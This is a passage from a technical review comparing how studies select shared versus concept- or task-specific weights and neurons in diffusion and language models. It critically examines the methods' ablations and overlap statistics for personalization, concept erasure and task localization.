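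These scores are based on the best of 50 images that Liao and colleagues generated for each prompt, and they don't explain how they chose it. If quality followed a normal distribution, the best of 50 would on average be 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so selection also favours methods with variable output. A method that draws the right dog once in 50 attempts could score very well. Kumari and colleagues also generated 50 images for each of their 20 prompts, but they evaluated all 1,000.

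Some of the baselines may be weaker than they should be. Liao and colleagues wrote their own versions of Orthogonal Adaptation and Continual Diffusion because no official code was available. In their table, Custom Diffusion scores almost five points below Textual Inversion on single-concept likeness, whereas Kumari and colleagues found the opposite order. Kumari and colleagues trained for 250 steps per concept, while Liao and colleagues used 2,500 steps at half the learning rate. It isn't clear that this difference explains the low score, but it makes the comparison with Custom Diffusion, the method closest to CNS, less convincing.

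Participants in the study preferred CNS by a wide margin. If the six methods were equally good, each would have received about 17% of the choices. But 15 of the 20 prompts combined several concepts, which suits CNS, and participants picked the best match among five images per method, so their choices partly reflected each method's best images. According to the supplement, CNS still has problems with attribute binding, where one object's features appear on another. To correct this, Liao and colleagues used a technique from Mix-of-Show that assigns each concept to a region of the picture.

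CLIP-I isn't a very reliable test of identity either. When Liu, Simsar and colleagues searched for the nearest neighbours of one reference photograph, CLIP and DINO returned similar-looking images of different concepts. DreamSim, a measure trained partly on human similarity judgments, returned the right concept despite changes in pose and background.

### What the ablations test

To test whether the choice of weights matters, Liao and colleagues trained an equal number of randomly picked weights with the same penalty. They also trained the concept mask without the penalty.

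| Weights trained | Penalty | One concept: CLIP-I | One concept: CLIP-T | Several concepts: CLIP-I | Several concepts: CLIP-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Yes | 73.15 | 73.30 | 65.05 | 72.92 |
| Concept mask | No | 73.06 | 74.65 | 66.89 | 77.02 |
| Concept mask | Yes | 74.88 | 76.95 | 67.21 | 79.22 |

Training the weights in the concept mask beats training random weights by 1.7 points on single-concept likeness and 3.7 on text alignment. The penalty makes a similar difference to single-concept likeness. But random weights still score higher on single-concept likeness than Textual Inversion, Custom Diffusion and Continual Diffusion do in the main comparison, and their CLIP-T on prompts with several concepts is higher than every competing method's. A good part of CNS's advantage may therefore come from training few weights with a penalty, or from how Liao and colleagues ran the test,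 regardless of which weights they trained.

The random baseline also provides little evidence about the general mask. If the random weights came from the key and value matrices, about 16% would be in the general mask, 5% in the concept mask, and 79% in neither. The experiment therefore mainly compares high-scoring weights with lower-scoring ones.

High-scoring weights have an advantage over randomly selected ones in training that needn't involve concepts. CNS uses the Adam optimizer, which rescales gradients so that most weights move by a similar amount per step. Changing a weight alters the output by the size of the change times the input, so weights on strong inputs change the output more. The Wanda score favours these weights.

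Liao and colleagues also measured how closely the model's images resembled the first concept as it learned six more. With the full method, the resemblance hardly declined, and it held up better than when they trained random weights, omitted the penalty, or trained all key and value weights. Training all key and value weights includes the general weights, but it also trains about 20 times as many weights as CNS, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the general weights.

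None of the reported experiments trains the base mask without the subtraction, so the contribution of the general mask, the most distinctive part of the method, is unmeasured. By the estimate above, the whole base mask is about four times the size of the concept mask, so any difference between training the two could come from size alone. A fairer test would also train a random quarter of the base mask and, separately, an equal number of general weights. If the random quarter did as well as the concept mask, subtraction would be no better than shrinking the base mask at random. If training the general weights taught the model the new dog equally well but damaged its pictures of other things, that would be good evidence for leaving those weights unchanged.

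### What the concept masks still share

Concept masks still overlap after the general mask is subtracted. Liao and colleagues report an average IoU of 0.24 between pairs, which means that two masks of equal size share about 39% of their weights. Random masks containing 5% of the weights would have an IoU of about 0.026, or about 0.03 if the general weights are excluded from the pool.

The overlap must have been much larger before subtraction, since two base masks of the sizes estimated above would have an IoU of about 0.75. Removing weights that nearly all prompts select inevitably lowers the overlap somewhat, so the drop isn't evidence that those weights serve a general function.

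The IoU across all seven concepts in a set is 0.02, compared with about 3 in a billion expected by chance. The pairwise figure implies that the seven masks together cover roughly 10% to 23% of the scored weights, so the weights common to all seven would make up about 4% to 9% of each mask.

This small remainder is mildly reassuring about the strict AND rule, which could leave nearly general weights out of the general mask and so let them appear in many concept masks. The seven-way figure suggests that there are few such weights, but it may miss some because it counts only weights that are in the mask of every caption of all seven concepts.

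Most of the sharing is therefore among only some of the concepts. These concepts could share parameters because their meanings are related, since each set contains two or three animals, and two dogs presumably have more in common than a dog and a watercolour style. Similar captions could also explain the sharing. The IoU for each pair would help to distinguish these explanations, but Liao and colleagues give only the average.

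In *Cones*, an earlier paper, Liu and colleagues addressed the same problem without a general mask. They selected key and value weights with a gradient score and described the intersection for two subjects as sparse, without giving a number. The score identified weights whose shrinking would lower a loss with two terms, one for reproducing the subject and one for preserving other images of the same category. If shrinking a weight would damage those other images, the second term counts against selecting it. By estimating this effect on images, the loss provides some of the protection that subtraction is meant to provide in CNS.

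The remaining overlap matters more as concepts accumulate. About 39% of the second concept's mask is already under the penalty, and the share will be larger for later concepts. Liao and colleagues criticize Continual Diffusion because all the earlier concepts restrict each new one, but CNS has a version of the same problem. Gromski and colleagues say that CNS allocates part of the model to each concept, so the model's capacity limits the number of concepts. If the masks didn't overlap, the weights outside the general mask would run out after about 17 concepts. CNS allows overlap, so the limit isn't that strict, but Liao and colleagues tested only seven concepts in a row. Gromski and colleagues tested their own method on up to 100. The DINO score for the first ten concepts fell from 0.617 to 0.557 after 50 concepts and to 0.531 after 100, so a shared network of fixed size also has a capacity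 problem.

### Later ways of choosing the weights

*SCNS*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, keeps the idea of selecting weights for each concept but treats the selection as a submodular optimization problem. A function $F$ on sets is submodular if adding an item helps less when the set is already larger:

$$F(A\cup\{v\})-F(A)\ \ge\ F(B\cup\{v\})-F(B)\quad\text{for } A\subseteq B.$$

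A weight that largely duplicates ones already chosen therefore adds little. CNS has no such rule, because it decides on each weight separately after ranking the rows. *SCNS* uses a facility-location objective, which usually rewards a set for containing something similar to each item it has to cover. To protect earlier concepts, it adds a risk estimate based on Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to a weight. It then builds the set greedily, taking into account the drawbacks of each choice. The method changes an average of 0.41% of all parameters per concept, about three times as many as CNS. *SCNS* reports state-of-the-art results for likeness and resistance to forgetting.

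*C2P-VAR*, the method of Li and colleagues, selects the 5% of cross-attention parameters with the largest gradients in Infinity-2B, a coarse-to-fine image model. Because the important parameters change during training, it recalculates the mask periodically and combines the versions with a logical OR. It penalizes parameters used by an earlier concept for moving away from their previous values. It does not pull parameters towards their pretrained values or use a general mask.

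Li and colleagues compared this method with their own version of CNS and several other methods. They first taught the model eight concepts and scored all 200 images per concept, without picking the best. They then ran a longer sequence of 15 concepts that began with the same eight. The third column of this table shows the average of their published scores for those eight concepts at the end of the longer sequence.

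| Method | DINO, eight concepts | DINO, same eight after 15 concepts | CLIP-T, eight concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 50.6 | 39.4 | 31.48 |
| Continual Diffusion | 60.0 | 56.1 | 31.85 |
| CNS | 45.3 | 45.2 | 32.58 |
| C2P-VAR | 68.2 | 68.5 | 31.14 |

CNS has the lowest likeness after eight concepts, and the gap to the others is far larger than the variation between random seeds. It more likely failed to learn the concepts properly than forgot them, since it lost almost nothing on the first eight after training on seven more, while ordinary LoRA lost 11 points. Its high CLIP-T fits this explanation. Li and colleagues replace the special word with the class name when they compute that score, so an image of an ordinary dog in the right setting can score well even if it looks nothing like the user's dog.

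Their version also differs from the original in ways that could reduce learning. Lacking official code, they selected 5% of whole rows instead of individual weights within every row. They used ImageNet captions for calibration, which may make the general mask specific to descriptions of objects. They trained for 300 steps instead of 500, and used a learning rate for the new word's vector that was 25 times lower than in the original. In Infinity-2B, the prompt influences the image not only through cross-attention, so the key and value matrices may be a worse place to add a concept than in Stable Diffusion. The low score is therefore weak evidence against the original CNS.

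The ablations of C2P-VAR are more informative about protecting shared weights. With none of its penalty, periodic mask updates or extra weighting of coarse scales, it scored 54.3 on DINO. Adding the penalty alone raised the score to 64.5, and the other two changes together added 3.6 points. Making the penalty 1,000 times stronger, which should almost freeze the weights that earlier concepts used, lowered the final score by only half a point. The remaining weights were evidently enough for learning new concepts.

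## Keeping shared weights while erasing several concepts

Concept Neuron Selection trains the weights it selects, whereas pruning methods set theirs to zero, so each additional concept to erase could remove a weight that other images need. ConceptPrune (Chavhan et al., ICLR 2025) tries to avoid this by comparing prompts with and without the concept. Forget-It-All (Deng et al., ICML 2026) uses a stricter version of this comparison, then counts how many unwanted concepts each weight is selected for and keeps the weights selected for most of them.

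### Comparing prompts with and without a concept

To find the weights for Van Gogh's style, Chavhan and colleagues pair "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" with "a cat", and do the same for 19 other everyday subjects. For objects, they pair prompts such as "a parachute in a forest" and "a forest". They run the denoiser on both sets and compute the Wanda score of every weight in the second feed-forward matrices at each step. Write $S^*$ for the score with the concept and $S$ for the score without it. A weight enters the mask for that step if

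$$S^*_{ij} \text{ is in the top } k\% \text{ of row } i \quad\text{and}\quad S^*_{ij} > S_{ij}.$$

They take the union of the masks from the early steps and set the selected weights to zero. To decide how many steps to include, they tried every number from 1 to 15 and looked at the images. With too few steps, the concept survived, and with more than ten, the images visibly degraded.

This works well for one object at a time. Over ten separate erasures, a classifier still recognized the erased object in 1.7% of images on average, and the objects meant to remain in 85.9%. Chavhan and colleagues also tried the reverse, zeroing weights that score lower with the concept. In their sample images, this removed the object and kept Van Gogh's style. These few images suggest that the comparison picks up a real difference between the weights, though they aren't strong evidence.

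It can isolate more than the intended concept, though. "A cat in the style of Van Gogh" differs from "a cat" partly in being a painting at all, so weights for painting in general can pass the test. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* reports signs of this in a model from which ConceptPrune had erased Van Gogh. When the model was asked for the styles of five other artists, a classifier failed to detect the requested style in 39.2% of images, up from 6.2% before the edit. For five everyday objects, the failure rate rose only from 0.7% to 0.9%. Chavhan and colleagues had found less of a problem using CLIP similarity. The styles of four other artists survived about as well as under UCE, which edits cross-attention weights with a closed-form solution.

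A weight can also pass when it should have cancelled out. To change the gender of people in a picture, Chavhan and colleagues contrasted prompts about men with prompts about women. Both sets describe people, so weights for people in general should score about the same on each. The edit changed the gender in about 87% of cases, but it sometimes removed the person.

### Why joining many masks damages other images

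To erase several objects, Chavhan and colleagues also combine the objects' masks with OR. They warn that erasing a very large number of objects this way may degrade images overall. The comparison $S^* > S$ makes this problem worse because it requires no margin.

Take a weight so large that it is always in the top 2% of its row, and suppose that its input doesn't respond to any of the unwanted concepts. Its two scores differ only by chance, so it has roughly even odds of entering the mask for any one concept, even if all the denoising steps agree. The probability that at least one of ten concepts selects it is

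$$1 - 0.5^{10} \approx 99.9\%.$$

If mistakes are independent, a weight that enters each mask by mistake with probability $q$ ends up in the union of $C$ masks with probability $1-(1-q)^C$. For $q = 0.1$, this is 65% with ten concepts and 99.5% with fifty. Strict AND discards more of the nearly general weights as prompts are added, and OR similarly collects more of them as concepts are added.

Deng and colleagues tested ConceptPrune on five objects to erase and five to keep. It erased the first five well, leaving 2.7% accuracy on them, but accuracy on the five it was meant to keep was only 52.4%, and on one of these, gas pumps, only 22.5%. The eight other methods in the test all kept over 70% accuracy on those five.

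### How Forget-It-All scores a weight

Deng and colleagues start from the Wanda score and multiply it by a measure of how closely the input follows the output:

$$U_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\|X_j\|_2\cdot\frac{|\langle X_j, Y_i\rangle|}{\|X_j\|_2\,\|Y_i\|_2}$$

$X_j$ holds the values of input $j$ at all positions in the picture, and $Y_i$ holds the values of output $i$. The fraction is the absolute cosine between them. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero.) An input with large values can still score low if its pattern across the picture is unrelated to the output's.

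The score has a simpler meaning than the formula suggests. Cancelling $\|X_j\|_2$ leaves $|W_{ij}\langle X_j,Y_i\rangle| / \|Y_i\|_2$. Since $Y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}X_j$, we have

$$\sum_j \frac{W_{ij}\langle X_j,Y_i\rangle}{\|Y_i\|_2} = \frac{\langle Y_i,Y_i\rangle}{\|Y_i\|_2} = \|Y_i\|_2.$$

Before taking absolute values, the scores in a row add up to the strength of that row's output. The absolute value drops the sign, so each final score measures how much of the output a weight either supplies or cancels. The cosine also differs from row to row, so one weight can pass while another on the same input fails, whereas under ConceptPrune's comparison they always pass or fail together.

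Next comes the contrast with a base prompt. For golf balls, the concept prompt might be "a golf ball on the table" and the base prompt "a table". Deng and colleagues generate several samples of each and compute

$$S_{ij} = \max(0,\ \mu_c - \mu_b - \sigma_b),$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_b$ are the mean scores with and without the concept, and $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation without it. They call this contrastive concept saliency. Subtracting $\sigma_b$ supplies the margin that ConceptPrune lacks. If a weight doesn't respond to the concept and its scores vary normally, it gets a positive saliency only about 1% to 3% of the time with ten samples of each kind, compared with about half the time under a bare comparison.

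This invented example has three weights in one row, and for simplicity every cosine is 1.

| Weight | Magnitude | Input norm without concept | Input norm with concept | Standard deviation of norm | Wanda score with concept | Contrastive saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 10 | 10.2 | 0.5 | 9.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.8 | 5 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 0.8 |

All three weights score at least slightly higher with the concept. If each method could pick only one, ConceptPrune would zero A, whose input hardly changes, and Forget-It-All would pick B. Magnitude still matters in Forget-It-All because the difference is multiplied by the size of the weight, so C scores close to B even though its input rises much less.

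In symbols, the combined score over the denoising steps, half mean saliency and half share of steps near the top, is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{2T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} S_{t,ij} + \frac{1}{2T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[S_{t,ij}>\tau_t]$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the layer's cut-off at step $t$, and $\mathbf{1}$ is one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. Over ten steps, a weight that meets the cut-off every time gains 0.5 from the second term, while one that meets it only once gains 0.05. The concept's mask then includes the weights whose $A_{ij}$ ranks near the top of both their row and their layer.

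### Counting the concepts that select each weight

With a mask $M^{(c)}$ for each of $C$ unwanted concepts, the method counts how many of them select each weight:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{c=1}^{C} M^{(c)}_{ij}$$

The method keeps a weight if $s_{ij}$, the number of concept masks that include it, is at least $\lceil\alpha C\rceil$, and sets it to zero if $0 < s_{ij} < \lceil\alpha C\rceil$. Here $C$ is the number of concepts, the brackets mean rounding up, and $\alpha$, between zero and one, is the concept-agnostic ratio. With ten concepts and $\alpha = 0.6$, the method keeps any weight that appears in six or more masks. This applies a count threshold to masks from unwanted concepts instead of masks from neutral prompts.

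The rule erases nothing when there is only one concept. If $C = 1$, then $\lceil\alpha\rceil = 1$ for every permitted $\alpha$, so each weight in the mask has a count of one, meets the threshold and is kept. More generally, the rule can zero a weight only if $\alpha C > 1$, which for two concepts means an $\alpha$ above 0.5. Deng and colleagues nevertheless recommend $\alpha = 0.6$ for explicit content and say that one concept, "naked" or "sexual", is enough. Presumably they skip the count in that case. Using both words wouldn't obviously help, because the threshold would be two and the rule would keep the weights that respond to both, which may well be the ones most closely tied to nudity.

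That example points to a general weakness in the rule, which identifies general weights from the list of concepts to erase. If someone erased ten dog breeds, the masks for most of them would include the weights for dogs. The rule would then spare those weights, and some of the breeds might survive. It would not protect weights that matter for cats or houses unless the breeds shared them too. Counting how many of the concepts to keep rely on each weight would address the problem more directly.

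The results on artists' styles fit this concern. Erasure was stable for objects once $\alpha$ reached 0.6, but for five painters it needed 0.8. With five concepts, these values correspond to thresholds of three and four concepts, so the two settings differ only in how they treat weights selected for exactly three painters. Those weights evidently had to be removed to erase the styles, and many of them probably serve painting in general.

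### The ten-class test

In their main test, Deng and colleagues erased all ten Imagenette classes from Stable Diffusion 1.5 at once. The classes come from ImageNet and include churches, chain saws and French horns. The table compares Forget-It-All with ConceptPrune, UCE and two methods that involve training: SalUn, which retrains weights chosen by gradient, and SPM, which trains small adapters.

| Method | Erased objects still recognized (%) | CLIP-T on COCO |
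|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 90.3 | 31.42 |
| SPM | 47.3 | 30.77 |
| SalUn | 23.2 | 29.93 |
| UCE | 8.6 | 29.25 |
| ConceptPrune | 7.3 | 27.93 |
| Forget-It-All | 1.9 | 29.56 |

Forget-It-All erases the most and has a higher CLIP-T than the other two methods that erase over 90% of the objects, but its CLIP-T is still almost two points below the unedited model's. In the test with five classes to keep, its accuracy on those classes was 76.7%, compared with 52.4% for ConceptPrune.

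It's hard to tell how much damage the 76.7% reflects, because the unedited model's score of about 94% on the same five classes comes from the ten-class test, and the two tests don't seem comparable. With Forget-Me-Not and MACE, another erasure method, parachutes were recognizable in about 90% of images when they were the class to be erased, but in only about 80% when they were a class to be kept.

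The ablation on $\alpha$ measures what the count rule contributes. The number of spared weights comes from a separate table for the Imagenette experiments.

| $\alpha$ | Concepts needed to spare a weight | Weights spared | Erased objects still recognized (%) | CLIP-T on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sparing | – | 0 | 1.6 | 28.32 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 127 | 1.7 | 29.12 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 1,348 | 1.9 | 29.46 |
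| 0.4 | 4 | 6,014 | 5.2 | 29.78 |

Even without sparing shared weights, the method beats ConceptPrune on both measures, so better scoring and tuning account for the whole improvement in erasure. The count rule slightly weakens erasure but improves the other images. At $\alpha = 0.6$, it raises CLIP-T by 1.14 points, recovering 37% of what the full union had lost. The remaining loss comes from weights selected for fewer than six concepts.

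The first 127 weights account for most of that gain. Sparing them adds 0.80 points, while sparing the next 1,221 adds only 0.34. Those 127 are 0.06% of the weights selected. Sparing that many at random would presumably make no visible difference, although Deng and colleagues don't report such a control. The gain is better evidence that the weights are general than their recurrence is, because it reflects how removing them affects images.

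Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.4 also spares weights that four or five objects select, and the erased objects begin to reappear. The increase is between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points for every class. These weights may help the model draw objects in general, which would make them useful for both the erased objects and other images.

Forget-It-All has a CLIP-T of 29.56 in the main comparison and 29.46 in the ablations, and gas pumps remain recognizable in 5.0% or 5.4% of images, depending on the table. These differences are too small to change any of the conclusions above. The paper also describes the score as using 50 samples per prompt type but lists ten in the experimental settings. All these results are for ordinary prompts, and attacks that search for unusual inputs can bring back some of what each method erased.

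When Deng and colleagues added 40 ImageNet classes to the original ten, their method could erase up to 45 objects before image quality fell below what they considered acceptable. They expect quality to degrade further with hundreds of concepts, because the method would have to remove more weights.

### Why so few weights are shared

At $\alpha = 0.6$, the rule spares 1,348 of the 207,571 weights that at least one concept selects, or 0.65%. Liao and colleagues found that 53% of a mask was common to all their prompts. These percentages have different denominators, but the published counts allow a fairer comparison. Subtracting the number of weights spared at one threshold from the number spared at the next gives a histogram of how many concepts select each weight.

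| Concepts that select the weight | Weights | Share of all selected weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 165,009 | 79.5% |
| 2 or 3 | 36,548 | 17.6% |
| 4 | 3,161 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 1,505 | 0.7% |
| 6 | 848 | 0.4% |
| 7 | 373 | 0.2% |
| 8 or more | 127 | 0.06% |

By these counts, weights selected for six or more concepts make up about 3% of an average mask. Weights selected for all ten make up less than 0.5%, which is the figure to compare with 53%. The counts fall steadily as the number of concepts sharing a weight rises, so the weights shared by all ten do not form a distinct group. "Concept-agnostic" is therefore a matter of degree here, and no value of $\alpha$ falls at a natural break in the counts.

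The counts are probably averages per layer, although the table doesn't label them as such. If they were totals across all 16 matrices, which hold about 50 million weights, 207,571 would be only 0.4%, less than the recommended cut-off for even one concept. The table's percentage column shows values near 0.06, which matches 6% of the 3.1 million weights in an average layer. Six percent of all 16 matrices would be about 3 million weights, consistent with the statement that the method prunes under 0.3% of the model. The shares in the histogram are the same whether the counts are averages or totals.

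The contrast with Liao and colleagues arises mainly because Forget-It-All subtracts the base prompt's score before counting anything. A large weight on a steady input scores equally high for "a golf ball on the table" and "a table", so its saliency is zero. Such weights fill the general mask of Concept Neuron Selection, but in Forget-It-All most of them never enter a mask, so they escape pruning even without the count rule.

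The tighter cut-off must matter too. In the earlier illustration with normally distributed magnitudes, 100 masks of the top 30% share 53% when input norms vary by 12% between prompts. With the same variation and no subtraction, ten masks of the top 1% would share about 16%. If the norms varied by 40%, those ten masks would share only about 0.01%. Hidden features in the feed-forward layers could easily vary more than text features do, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gap is due to subtraction, but we could find out by counting the overlap again without the base prompt.

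Subtraction also changes what "shared" means. A weight selected for six objects responds more strongly when any of them is added to a scene. It may help to put an object in the foreground, or it may respond to the longer prompt. Deng and colleagues describe these weights as supporting general image generation, and the gain in CLIP-T is consistent with that, but subtraction would exclude a weight that every image uses equally.

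### Other reference prompts

A stricter contrast is possible when most scores are exactly zero. In *A Single Neuron Works*, He, Weng and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The autoencoder represents each token's vector using 3,072 features, with at most 32 active at a time. They compared 100 pairs of prompts, such as "a photo of a naked woman" and "a photo of a woman", and kept only features that were active with the concept and never active without it.

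This removes anything shared with the reference prompts, however strongly it responds to the concept. As with a strict AND, one counterexample is enough. Suppressing only the highest-ranked feature reduced nudity detections from 646 to 25, while CLIP-T on COCO fell only from 31.34 to 30.97. However, the autoencoder's training prompts included those used in the nudity test, so the result may somewhat overstate the effect.

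*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* introduced CeFlune, which compares a concept prompt, such as "parachute", with a much looser reference, empty text. The idea comes from brain imaging, where researchers compare activity during a task with activity at rest. CeFlune also works at a far coarser scale, selecting whole linear modules, each a full weight matrix with its biases. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 264 of them.

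For each module, CeFlune measures how evenly activity is spread over the output and subtracts the same measure for the input. The measure is essentially the sum of absolute values divided by the Euclidean norm, so doubling all the values leaves it unchanged. CeFlune averages the result over 60 random starting points at each denoising step, which gives one curve with the concept and one without. It selects the module if the rank correlation between the two curves is not statistically significant. If the concept raised a module's response by the same amount at every step, the ranks would stay the same and the module would never be selected. The method therefore detects changes in how the response varies across steps.

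Using empty text as the baseline removes only what the model does without a prompt. A module that responds to any word can therefore look specific to every concept, so one would expect the selected sets to overlap considerably. Across 40 concepts in seven categories, the IoU between sets reached 0.71 for some pairs from different categories. The sets for buildings were visibly similar to one another, while those in other categories were less uniform. The sets are small; "church" and "parachute" have six modules each. Two sets of six that share five modules have an IoU of 5/7, or 0.71, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance.

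The selection is also fairly noisy. For "parachute", sets found with 30 of the 60 starting points had an average IoU of 0.75 with the set found using all 60. The sets for some pairs of different concepts therefore overlap almost as much as these sets for a single concept.

CeFlune edits shared modules rather than sparing them. Because zeroing these modules could affect several concepts, it retrains them with a loss that steers the model away from the target concept and limits other changes. Averaged over six concepts, the target was undetected in 96.8% of images after retraining, compared with 87.5% after zeroing the same modules. CLIP-T on COCO captions was 25.75 for the unedited model, 24.57 after retraining, and 21.47 after zeroing. These results support retraining whole modules instead of zeroing them, but they don't count against zeroing individual weights, which can remove far fewer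 parameters. The six modules for "parachute" contain 11.2 million parameters, while ConceptPrune zeroes about 1 million.

The choice of modules matters less than the headline result suggests. Retraining random modules with the same loss left the concept undetected in 67% of images when the number of modules matched CeFlune's, and in 74% when the number of parameters matched. The rate for the unedited model is 14%, so random modules achieve roughly two thirds to three quarters of CeFlune's improvement, with slightly higher CLIP-T.

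To erase five concepts together, CeFlune takes the union of their module sets and trains on the average of the five losses. The mean erasure rate was 83.9%, compared with 96.2% when it erased the same concepts separately. The rate fell from 94% to 65% for nudity and from 88% to 67% for churches, but stayed above 89% for the other three concepts.

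## Shared and task-specific units in language models

The same procedure applies to language models, with tasks or languages in place of visual concepts. MathNeuro, introduced in *Math Neurosurgery* (2024), is the closest counterpart to the concept mask. It scores a model's weights on a mathematics task and on a general language task, then keeps those important for mathematics but not for general language. Without this subtraction, many of the weights that score highest on mathematics might only help the model read the question.

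Most other work on language models selects hidden units instead of weights and tests them by setting their activations to zero and running a benchmark. Liao and colleagues report no experiment that switches off their general neurons. Several language-model studies have switched off sets of units that include the shared ones, which comes closer to testing whether shared units have a general function.

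### Scoring units by their effect on the answer

Onami and colleagues looked for units specific to legal reasoning in seven open-weight models. Five of their seven tasks were multiple-choice: three legal benchmarks covering Chinese, US and Swiss law (LexEval, LexGLUE and LEXam), a medical exam (MedQA) and a test of physical common sense (PIQA). The other two, GSM8K for school mathematics and WMT19 for translation, required written answers.

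For an input $x$ with correct output $y$, they score unit $i$ by multiplying its activation by a gradient:

$$A_i = h_i\,\frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial h_i}$$

The score used by Onami and colleagues estimates how far the probability of the correct output would fall if a unit's activation were set to zero. It simplifies the score that Dai and colleagues used for knowledge neurons by taking the gradient only at the actual activation and assuming that the probability changes linearly from there to zero. A single backward pass then scores every unit, but the estimate can be poor where the probability has levelled off. Suppose that raising a unit's activation from 0 to 1 lifts the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and raising it further changes nothing. At an activation of 2, the unit scores zero, although switching it off would cut the probability from 0.9 to 0.1.

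Unlike the Wanda score, this score is zero for a unit whose output later layers don't use, so size alone can't put a unit on every list. The score is also signed, and Onami and colleagues average it over a task's training questions before keeping the top 0.5% of units, so a unit that helps on half the questions and hurts equally on the rest is excluded.

They then set the selected units to zero and ran separate test questions. Accuracy fell close to zero in most cases. In Qwen3-8B, for example, PIQA accuracy fell from 78.8% to 0%, while zeroing the same number of random units left it at 72.6%. Each PIQA question has two possible answers, so a model that had lost only its common sense would still score about 50% by guessing. Qwen3-8B had almost certainly stopped giving usable answers. The units selected for a task therefore seem to include some that the model needs to answer in the expected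 form at all.

### Units on all seven lists

Seven random lists of this density would have almost no units in common. The table shows how many units appear on all seven lists in each model, and what happened to the other tasks when Onami and colleagues zeroed one task's full list.

| Model | Units on each list | On all seven lists | Share of a list | Effect on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
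| Qwen3-8B | 5,529 | 316 | 5.7% | Nearly all fail |
| Qwen3-14B | 8,396 | 474 | 5.6% | Nearly all fail |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9,338 | 1,310 | 14.0% | Little |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4,945 | 359 | 7.3% | Little |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,305 | 0 | 0% | Little |
| Olmo-3-7B | 5,488 | 1,078 | 19.6% | Nearly all fail, except with the GSM8K and LexGLUE lists |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,570 | 2,055 | 36.9% | Nearly all fail, except with the GSM8K list |

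Onami and colleagues then removed the shared units from every list and zeroed the rest. In Olmo, Llama and the two Qwen models, this lowered accuracy on the task that the list came from and left accuracy on the others largely unchanged. The lists in the remaining three models were already fairly task-specific. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that, after excluding the units common to several tasks, the remaining ones mainly affected their own task.

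Onami and colleagues conclude that some models contain units with a general role across all tasks. The Qwen results fit this well. In Qwen3-8B, switching off a list of units disabled nearly every task. With 316 of those units (about 0.03% of all units scored) taken off the list, switching off the rest disabled only one task.

The other models fit this pattern less well. Every full list contains all the shared units, so zeroing any one list switches off all of them. In Gemma-3-12B, this removed 1,310 units that rank in the top 0.5% for all seven tasks, yet performance on the other six tasks mostly held up. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the GSM8K list switched off all 2,055 shared units without lowering accuracy on the other tasks. Those tasks evidently did not need the shared units, even though these units scored near the top for every task.

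The other Llama lists must have been destructive for a more complicated reason. Zeroing the whole GSM8K list, including the shared units, spared the other tasks. So did zeroing the MedQA list, for example, without the shared units. But zeroing the whole MedQA list disabled nearly everything. Perhaps some units can substitute for others, and the damage appears only when the substitutes are off too. The score can't reveal this because it measures one unit at a time. Zeroing the shared units alone would help settle the question, but Onami and colleagues don't report that test.

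GPT-OSS-20B has no shared units, though this may be due to one odd task. Its PIQA list barely overlaps with the other six, and under strict AND a single outlier can empty the intersection. The PIQA list is doubtful because the unmodified model scored only 11.2% on that task, far below chance, and zeroing its supposed PIQA units raised the score to 23.1%. Zeroing random units raised it to 38.9%. The legal lists in this model overlap substantially with those for medicine and mathematics, so a rule requiring six of the seven lists might well have found some shared units. The evidence that the model's lists are task-specific is also weak, because accuracy on three of the tasks was already below 12% and had little room to fall. Gemma-4-E4B has the same problem.

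As with image models, the result depends on the cut-off. When Onami and colleagues selected the top 1% of units for each list, setting the units in one list to zero brought scores on all the tasks close to zero. When they selected the top 0.3%, some lists were task-specific without any subtraction, including those for PIQA in both Qwen models.

The answer format may explain some of the sharing of units between tasks. The lists of units for the three legal tasks overlap relatively strongly with one another and, in four models, substantially with the lists for medicine and common sense. Onami and colleagues suggest that these units are important for reasoning in general. But these five tasks are also the only multiple-choice ones, so the units may instead help the model pick a listed option. Asking the legal questions in open-ended form would help separate the two explanations, although the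 answers would be harder to grade.

### SelectInfer and the meaning of overlap

*SelectInfer* (Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues, 2026) looks for general-purpose units in order to run language models on a small device with 8 GB of memory, loading only 70% of the feed-forward units in most layers. It scores each unit by summing its absolute activation over all tokens. This is close to the input part of the Wanda score for the second feed-forward matrix, with absolute values in place of squares. The score doesn't measure how the unit affects the output.

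In Llama 3.2-3B, they selected the top 40% of units in each layer for question answering, summarization and translation. Within a task, masks from different batches of ten prompts overlapped by 58.6% to 69.5%. They report conflicting overlaps between masks from different tasks. One result is 68% to 72% for each pair of tasks and about 60% for all three, which they take as evidence of a general-purpose core. The other is only 24% to 26%, which they take as evidence that each task has its own units. They describe both results as the overlap between the top 40% of units for different tasks, but never define overlap.

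The table shows what the lower figure would mean under three definitions.

| Meaning of "24% to 26%" | Value expected by chance | Implied share of one mask |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one mask | 40% | 24% to 26% |
| IoU | 25% | 39% to 41% |
| Share of all units in the layer | 16% | 60% to 65% |

If the overlap figure is an IoU, masks from different tasks overlap no more than random masks do, and there is no evidence of general-purpose units. If it is the share of one mask's units that also appear in another, the masks overlap even less than random ones. Neither reading is compatible with the 60% core, because three masks can't have more units in common than any two of them do.

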